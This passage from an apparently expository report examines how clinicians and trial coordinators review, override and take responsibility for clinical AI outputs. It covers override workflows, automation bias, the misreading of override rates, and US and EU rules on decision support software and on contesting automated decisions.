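| Group | Clinicians | Decisions the advice did not influence | Partly influenced | Fully changed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

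The largest group of doctors negotiated with the software, using part of its advice and deciding the rest themselves. One agreed with the advice to give both treatments but would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. Another settled the general plan himself and was glad to take the exact dose from the software. A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" would record both decisions wrongly.

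Explanations made the advice seem more useful but barely changed the clinicians' decisions. The clinicians chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time when they saw the advice, whatever its format, and 33% of the time when they didn't see it. It is impossible to tell which decisions were right, because the records contain only the outcome of the treatment each patient received.

Eleven of the clinicians said they would want to examine the patient next, for example by raising her legs to see whether her circulation improved, which would suggest that fluids would help. One said that if they disagreed with the AI, they would test this at the bedside before deciding how much fluid to give. The model had no access to the results of such tests. A useful design would therefore show both the reasons for the advice and the quickest test that could settle the disagreement.

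In *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven doctors who work with cancer images. The doctors' trust depended less on whether they accepted AI in general than on experiences in which they could contest its results. In clinical work, they wanted to supervise it personally. Seven interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but it fits the way staff at Duke adjusted their trust over time.

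Goodwin, Armstrong and colleagues showed a prototype prescreening tool to eight trial coordinators in South Carolina in focus groups, reported in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Study Matching* (2025). The coordinators wanted to see where in the record the software had found each criterion. They also described "gatekeeper" criteria, which exclude most patients and which they check first to save time. A tool can check criteria in the same order, but misreading a gatekeeper criterion then does the most damage, so these criteria deserve the most careful testing.

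Coordinators wanted to be able to change the tool after launch because they often learn which criteria are gatekeepers only once a trial starts, and these can differ between hospitals. They also suggested a "watch list" for patients whose reason for exclusion may be temporary. The coordinators were reacting to a demonstration, and they might respond differently after months of daily use.

### One override from start to finish

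In the earlier example, prescreening software excluded a man from a heart failure trial because a February note named a blood thinner. The software missed a March phone note in which a nurse told him to stop "the new tablets", and by June he had been off the drug long enough to join. A coordinator found him in a random sample of rejected patients.

The hospital has to decide whether staff see the software's label before or after they form their own opinion. Making them commit first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the software. Other forms make the user wait for the advice or ask for it. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three such designs in 2021 in a study of 199 people who had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who got ordinary explanations, but participants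 gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

The clinical evidence is less clear. German radiologists, who had to read each examination unaided first, rejected about half of the software's safety-net alerts. That shows some independence, but not that the rejections were right. When Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the software's answer first with those who assessed the case first, the former did at least as well, probably because the software was more accurate than the physicians. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered the software's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which one side handed its work to the other.

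A first judgment is still useful as the only record of what the coordinator thought before the label could influence her. With it, the hospital can later tell whether the software changed her mind for better or worse. Making this judgment takes time, so if a full chart takes 20 minutes, she could judge only the pivotal condition, here the blood thinner, and only for the patients in the sample. She reads the February note and answers "cannot tell".

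The screen then has to show her more than the passage that supports the label. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that decision support give the evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of a recommendation. For this patient, the software would search once for signs that he takes the drug and once for signs that he stopped. The second search might find the March phone call, or a pharmacy record with no new prescription since February. But that search could fail in the same way as the first if it looks only for the drug's name.

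Existing tests cover only parts of this idea. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, one format showed five possible treatments with a score for each. Some clinicians liked comparing them, but they found the cases harder than without any advice, and their choices agreed with the software no more often. The ranked list of diagnoses that misled radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study gave only short reasons for each. It is an open question whether evidence against each diagnosis would have protected them, and adding it would have given them more to read.

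The same format in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also showed how often other clinicians had chosen each treatment for similar patients. Four participants found this reassuring. Three worried that it would lead novices to repeat common mistakes, and one said, "I'm highly suspect of what other people do." Because the scores and the colleagues' choices appeared together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. In trial recruitment, past decisions are most useful when they clarify a rule. If the investigator has ruled that a nurse's phone note counts as proof that a patient stopped a drug, the coordinator should know. Knowing how many colleagues rejected similar patients is much less useful, since they may all have trusted the same label.

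She decides that the man should go forward to formal screening and records why. A free-text box is quick to build but hard to analyse, and a long form discourages people from overriding at all. A short record with a few fixed categories is a reasonable compromise:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | "Not eligible", 3 June, with the version of the software |
| Pivotal condition | Blood thinner in the past 30 days |
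| Passage the software used | Clinic note, 12 February |
| First judgment | Cannot tell |
| Evidence against the output | Phone note, 9 March, and no prescription since February |
| Type of fault | Software missed a later note |
| Decision | Send to formal screening |
| Second reviewer | Investigator, agreed 4 June |
| Still to do | Book visit, enter stop date, check similar patients |

The software can fill in the first three rows itself. The type of fault matters most for what happens next, because a typing error, a misread criterion and an objection to the rule go to different people. The form should also let her accept part of an output, for example when she agrees that a patient is ineligible but for a different reason.

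A second reviewer can catch a mistaken override. Here the investigator checks the phone note and agrees that "the new tablets" were the blood thinner. If she sees the coordinator's conclusion first, she may adopt it, so for difficult cases she should judge the evidence before she sees the decision. Maoro and Geierhos describe a method by Henin and Le Métayer for settling such disputes, in which the challenger must cite a rule and the other side must use evidence to defend or revise the decision. The method suits eligibility criteria because the rules are already in writing.

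If the investigator reviews only overrides, the coordinator creates extra work for both of them whenever she disagrees with the software, so under pressure she will tend to agree with it. The investigator can reduce this bias by also reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs, which takes more of her time but can reveal errors that the coordinator let through.

The override doesn't help the patient until someone contacts him. At Duke, a physician's "yes" put the patient on a page that the nurse kept checking until treatment was complete. A trial team can follow up in a similar way by making a booking and setting a deadline. If the patient had stopped the drug only last week, the coordinators would put him on their watch list with the date he becomes eligible.

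His medication list and the software still need correcting. Someone with the authority to edit the list enters the date he stopped taking the drug, so that the next trial's search will read it correctly. The developers then have to find out why the software missed the phone note. They might widen its search to include phone notes, but they should test the change on past cases before release, because the wider search could bring in irrelevant passages and cause new mistakes.

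Qian treats such reviewer corrections as feedback for improving prompts, searches and the rules for when a person must check the output. The framework is conceptual, and it counts the cost of validation and oversight against the savings. The software can also learn the reviewers' mistakes. In the trial of primary-care alerts, experts considered fewer than a third of the clinicians' decisions justified, so a model retrained on similar decisions would learn from many bad ones. Someone should confirm corrections before they go into the system.

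Other patients probably have the same problem. The software can list everyone it excluded because of the blood thinner and run the repaired search on them. If it excluded 140 people and the repaired search changes 12 labels, a coordinator can read those 12 charts in about four hours. She should also warn the teams whose trials use the same search. A corrected label can't help patients whose trial has since closed, but their doctors can look for another trial if somebody tells them. This last step takes little work compared with the first search, and it helps more people than the original override did.

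### What overseers need

A workflow like this depends on someone who can carry it out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of her own conduct (not exhausted, for example), and be motivated to do the job well. The first two overlap with the means, authority and grounds that contesting requires. The other two concern her working life, which hospitals can neglect even when the software is well designed.

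Faas and colleagues held four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists who checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to make sure that borderline answers were graded fairly.

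The researchers identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, insight into what the AI can do and how it decides, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. They combined these with a theory of good work to produce 12 design considerations. The workshops were small and unrelated to medicine, but a coordinator with a list of flagged charts would probably recognize the frustration of having to check everything quickly. A hospital could give her fewer cases, selected because the software is likely to get them wrong, and enough time to read each one.

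Authority is harder to arrange because one person rarely has all of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. A radiologist who corrects the software's report for one patient provides real-time oversight. Someone who studies many cases and has the model retrained provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's example, software checks head CT scans for bleeding. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for declining accuracy. The hospital gives both of them time for this work and gives front-line radiologists a way to reach them.

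The man with the blood thinner needs at least two of these layers. His coordinator can send him to screening, but she cannot change how the software searches. Unless she has a way to reach someone who can, she will have to correct the same mistake for the next patient. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Their framework comes from discussions among specialists in several fields, and hospitals have yet to show that following it reduces errors.

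Training should cover the particular system and its known faults. A general course on language models did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors. At Duke, project staff trained the nurses one-to-one during their shifts in the first two weeks, and two nurses had helped design the system. Neither measure was tested separately, but both gave nurses practice with real alerts and someone to ask.

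### How override rates mislead

Hospitals that keep override records can easily count how often staff reject an output, but managers can misread that rate. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the system is good, nor a high one that staff are stubborn. If alerts were as accurate as those of Sepsis Watch, a physician who never made a mistake would reject 80% of them. The 86% cancellation rate of Duke's earlier tool therefore doesn't prove that staff were careless. The many repeated pop-ups and the lack of improvement in patients' outcomes are better evidence that something was wrong.

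A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. With *a* again as the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that staff correct and *w* the share of right outputs that they wrongly override, the rate is

$$\text{override rate} = (1-a)\,c + a\,w$$

Suppose it falls from 18% to 12%. Better software could have caused this, or staff who have stopped paying attention. Per 1,000 outputs:

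| | Wrong outputs | Of these, corrected | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 100 | 80 | 18% | 180 |
| Software improves | 50 | 25 | 95 | 12% | 120 |
| Staff grow careless | 200 | 40 | 80 | 12% | 240 |

The same drop can accompany a third fewer errors or a third more.

Agreement rates also overstate the software's influence. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians made the recommended choice in about 30 of the 72 decisions, but the advice had fully changed their minds in only 12. The researchers had also picked cases in which the model's advice differed from what clinicians usually do, so the disagreement rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice. Both rates cover only the outputs that people see. If staff review only patients labelled "eligible", they will override no wrongful rejections, however many there are.

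Managers can make override figures less reliable by using them to judge staff. Four of the counsellors who tried CORE-MI feared that employers would misuse its scores, and employers could misuse an override log in the same way. A coordinator who knows that her manager considers a 5% override rate normal has a reason to stop overriding at 5%, or to correct charts without recording it. Developers then lose the reports they need.

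To measure how well people correct the software's errors, a hospital has to establish the right answer for a random sample that includes both accepted and overridden outputs. Someone who has seen neither the label nor the first reviewer's decision should judge each case. The sample must be large if the software is rarely wrong. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 contains about 20 errors, and an estimated correction rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Reviewing that sample at 20 minutes per chart would take about 133 hours. Hospitals that use the same software could share the work, provided they also record differences in their thresholds and patients.

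## Legal duties and responsibility for the decision

An override log can record who rejected an output and why. When a wrong output harms a patient, somebody must also answer for it. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens calls the person who must answer the actor and the one who judges the forum. Several actors usually share responsibility for one clinical output, and they answer to different forums:

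| Actor | Answers for | Forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the software works as described | Device regulators, customers, courts | Withdrawal from the market, damages |
| Hospital | The choice of software, its threshold and the time staff have for checks | Regulators, courts | Fines, damages |
| Clinician | Care she gives with the software's help | Licensing board, employer, courts | Loss of licence, damages |
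| Trial investigator | The trial at her site, including work she delegates to a coordinator | Sponsor, ethics committee, inspectors | Exclusion from research |
| Ethics committee | Its approval of the trial and the recruitment plan | The regulator that oversees it | Limits on what it may approve |

In an earlier example, somebody typed a 67-year-old woman's eGFR as 28 instead of 58, and prescreening software left her off the list for a heart failure trial. The typist made the mistake, but the hospital chose a workflow in which nobody reviews rejections, and the investigator accepted the resulting list. Each of them could be asked to justify their part, but probably nobody will ask, because the woman doesn't know the list exists. The ethics committee is better placed to ask, since before approving the recruitment plan it can demand to know how the site will find wrongful rejections.

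### Blame without control

A hospital can appear to fill this gap by naming an overseer. Suppose it asks a coordinator to approve 300 "not eligible" labels in an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each. If an audit later finds the woman's label, it will have the coordinator's approval on it. The coordinator could have opened that chart, but reading all 300 at 20 minutes each would have taken 100 hours.

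Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of Duke's sepsis nurses, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a nominal overseer takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the organisations that built and bought the system.

It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have changed. The coordinator should answer for ignoring a new kidney result that was on her screen, and her managers should answer for her having only 12 seconds, because only they could have given her more time.

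### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a health professional's ability to check an output helps determine whether the government regulates decision support software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as diagnoses and test results, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

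The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its current reading of the test in guidance issued on 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from three weeks earlier. FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet the last criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or corrupted data. Developers may use another approach if it lets a professional review the basis of the advice.

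Such information would help a coordinator notice that an eGFR is missing, or that the developers tested the model on few people like her patient, but it would not faithfully explain an individual output. FDA considers it helpful for professionals to see how the software's logic applied to the patient, but its recommendations on describing the algorithm let the level of detail vary with the user. A developer could therefore try to qualify with a neural network by documenting its data and tests well.

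Software that marks mammograms remains a device because it analyses images. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also remains a device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. By this reasoning, a deterioration score used to call a nurse to the bedside is a device even if the nurse can see every input.

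The test does not clearly apply to trial prescreening. The exemption concerns advice about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and a label that compares a patient with a protocol may not be such advice. Prescreening software might not be a medical device at all. TrialGPT 2.0's recommendations are closer to treatment advice because they compare a trial with standard care.

The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version in that it more explicitly permits software to recommend a single option, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. FDA will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. A list of options may not leave more room for judgment than a single recommendation. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, a ranked list misled the radiologists more often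 than a single diagnosis did.

According to National Law Review, the agency also removed most of the language that treated software as doing more than making recommendations just because a decision was urgent. It now considers urgency mainly when assessing whether a professional can review the basis of the advice. This is a better approach, since the problem with urgent alerts is usually the lack of time to check them.

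A weakness of the test is that it concerns the maker's intent, while the experiments on automation bias concern what users do. Planted errors in the advice misled the physicians in Pakistan, even though they had the time and training to review it. FDA discusses automation bias and notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice. But a developer could provide all the information FDA recommends and still sell software whose mistakes clinicians rarely catch.

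The exemption also affects who is likely to be blamed for a mistake. Exempt software can reach a hospital without FDA review of its accuracy, on the assumption that clinicians will make their own judgments. The developer can cite that assumption in its defence.

### Less disclosure in American health records

A second set of federal rules covers electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and Medicare pays less to many providers that don't use certified ones. An earlier ONC rule, HTI-1, required certified systems to give users a "model card" for predictive tools, describing how developers had designed and tested them. Ploug and Holm want patients to be able to obtain much of this information.

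On 28 October 2026, ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement. The change takes effect on 28 December, and the older duties remain in force until then, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The new rule also ends the programme's requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

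Low use of the cards at the bedside is plausible, because a nurse with a deteriorating patient has little reason to read a page about training data. But it is weak evidence that the cards were worthless, because the committee that decides whether to switch a model on needs that page, though perhaps only once.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that, without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that would bring new transparency requirements.

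Until then, a hospital that wants a model card has to get it through its contract, unless another law entitles it to the information. A large hospital group can probably insist on one, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC expects developers to invest what they save rather than lower their prices. Hospitals may therefore pay the same for software and do more of the checking themselves.

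Certified systems must still collect users' feedback on "evidence-based" interventions, such as a reminder that follows a clinical guideline. This duty does not extend to predictive models, even though a clinician who disagrees with a prediction has more trouble finding out what went wrong.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on developers of high-risk systems and on organisations that use them, such as hospitals. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26, quoted in *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence,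 training and authority", and to support them. The coordinator with 12 seconds per label would have a good argument that her hospital had not met this duty.

None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The new dates, set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, depend on why a system counts as high-risk. A system can count as high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it falls under a product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. A medical device is high-risk under Annex I if an outside body must assess it before sale.

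| Why the system is high-risk | Medical examples | Duties start | Patient's right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | Emergency patient triage, public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare, health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Product covered by Annex I | Most software that reads scans or predicts deterioration | 2 August 2028 | No |
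| Neither | Probably much trial prescreening software | No high-risk duties | No |

Article 86 contains the right to an explanation, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces its wording. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

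A patient whom triage software ranked as less urgent could use the right to an explanation under Article 86, but a woman whose mammogram was tagged "normal" by software generally could not, because that software is classified as high-risk as a medical device. Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals that they must explain a system's role and the main drivers of its output to affected people on request. They attribute this duty to Article 26, but Article 86 governs and is narrower than their advice. Their guide also predates the Omnibus and gives August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems.

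Article 86's starting date is uncertain. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Cuatrecasas describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), so on a literal reading it already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part. A hospital could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before 2 December 2027.

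### Whether the Act requires contestability

The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86 of the AI Act, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. That is a reasonable view of the right's purpose, but it does not establish that the Act makes AI decisions contestable.

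A patient can obtain an explanation of a decision under Article 86 and complain to a supervisory authority about a breach of the Act under Article 85, but neither article entitles her to have the decision reviewed or changed. A hospital that clearly explains its triage decision but refuses to reconsider it has satisfied Article 86.

The Act gives overseers more than it gives patients. Contesting an output requires grounds, means, authority and effect. Articles 13 and 14 should give an overseer some of the means, and Article 26 requires that she have authority. But she may be able to "reverse" an output without being able to get its cause corrected, such as the wrong eGFR in the 67-year-old woman's record. The Act's requirement that people can override high-risk systems therefore covers only part of contestability.

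### The right to contest an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, she can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

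The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes most clinical software. When a radiologist reads the images and decides whether to recall a woman, the decision is the radiologist's, however much the software influenced it. A hospital can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 by adding a human reviewer, and the patient then loses this right to contest it. A reviewer who examines the case may protect her better than the right would have, but if the reviewer approves every case in 12 seconds, she has neither protection. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that do not count a token gesture as review.

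In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency said that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score even though it could, and the lender would be answerable for a score it was unable to explain.

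The same split exists between hospitals and software vendors, so the judgment could matter in medicine. A vendor might be making automated decisions if it supplies eligibility scores on which a trial team draws strongly. But the case concerned credit, and the court set no figure for how often staff must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. Agreement alone would be a poor test, since a careful reviewer will usually agree with accurate software.

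If a European hospital used a workflow like RECTIFIER's, the patients most likely to fall under Article 22 would be those who never hear about the trial, because the software alone screens them out. It is debatable whether missing a trial invitation affects someone as significantly as the law requires. The argument that it does is stronger for a patient with advanced cancer and no other treatment left than for someone with a mild condition and several options.

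A person needs information about such a decision to contest it. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, much like a counterfactual explanation, might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

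The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, so a prescreening tool's fluent rationale would be inadequate if something else had determined the label. The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse an explanation. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

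In an opinion piece written before the AI Act was adopted, AlgoSoc asks what Article 86 of the Act adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. One answer is that Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" an output, so it can still apply when a person has reviewed the case. A patient in emergency triage may therefore have a right to an explanation but no right under Article 22 of the GDPR to contest the decision.

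Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already entitles people to some of the evidence they need to challenge a decision. The simplest example is the GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which applies however the hospital made its decision. The 67-year-old woman could use it to replace the 28 with 58 even if a person had reviewed her label. She would still need someone to rerun the search to get onto the trial list.

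### What is known about lawsuits

A clinician can be wrong by following an output or by rejecting one, and there is little evidence on how courts treat either mistake. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, searched three databases for American cases and found 12 entries about lawsuits and 19 about other reported harms. None involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI. (Two lawsuits appear twice among the 12 entries, so there were really ten.)

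Eleven of the 12 entries concerned AI used by insurers, state agencies or others not involved in the patient's care. In several cases, an insurer denied elderly patients care based on a prediction of how quickly they would recover, although their own physicians had said they needed care for longer. The physicians had no authority over the decision, so the patients had to go to court. Judges often stopped state agencies' systems quickly, while private companies' systems tended to stay in use longer.

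The absence of claims against physicians is only mildly reassuring. Many malpractice disputes end in private settlements, and a complaint about a missed cancer may never mention that software had also analyzed the scan. Mansi and Riedl also found that most of the poorly performing tools made for physicians disappeared after users complained, perhaps before they harmed enough people to cause lawsuits.

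Experiments with mock jurors have tested how AI advice affects judgments of physicians' liability. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice were less exposed to liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce their exposure. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it than if AI had missed it too.

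Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so they may decide differently. But a radiologist who believes these results has a reason to accept the software's mark on a scan when she would otherwise reject it, because she is unlikely to be sued over an unnecessary recall but might be sued over a missed cancer. If she overrides the software, recording her reasons could help her show that she used her judgment, although the record would also prove that the software had warned her.

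Mansi and Riedl support proposals to spread legal responsibility among physicians, developers, hospital administrators and others who shape a decision. The EU has moved partly in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient can claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible.

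### Who answers for trial recruitment

Few of these rules were written for trial recruitment. US device law may not cover prescreening software, and the EU AI Act does not list trial recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act also exempts AI that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, and a vendor might argue that its prescreening tool qualifies.

In *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool*, Rentzepis, Snyder and colleagues (2026) find that formal regulatory guidance and best practices for AI in recruitment remain limited. They examine the use of AI in five areas of recruitment and propose ethical recommendations for investigators, sponsors, regulators and ethics committees. Patients cannot enforce these recommendations against a team that ignores them.

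The established rules of Good Clinical Practice apply, and they hold the investigator responsible for work she delegates. She can hardly meet that responsibility if nobody can reconstruct how the software handled a patient's case. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* points out that prescreening tools often influence a trial without appearing in its protocol, because the trial is testing a drug and the software only helps run it. As a result, an ethics committee that reads the protocol may never learn that software will select the patients.

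The review proposes that sites use only "inspection-ready" AI, meaning that an inspector could work out afterwards how an output affected a decision. Its framework for judging readiness is preliminary and unvalidated. The override record for the man whose blood thinner kept him out of a heart failure trial would hold most of what an inspector needs, but it would exist only because a coordinator happened to find his chart. A site that keeps such records only for overrides would have none for patients whose labels nobody questioned.
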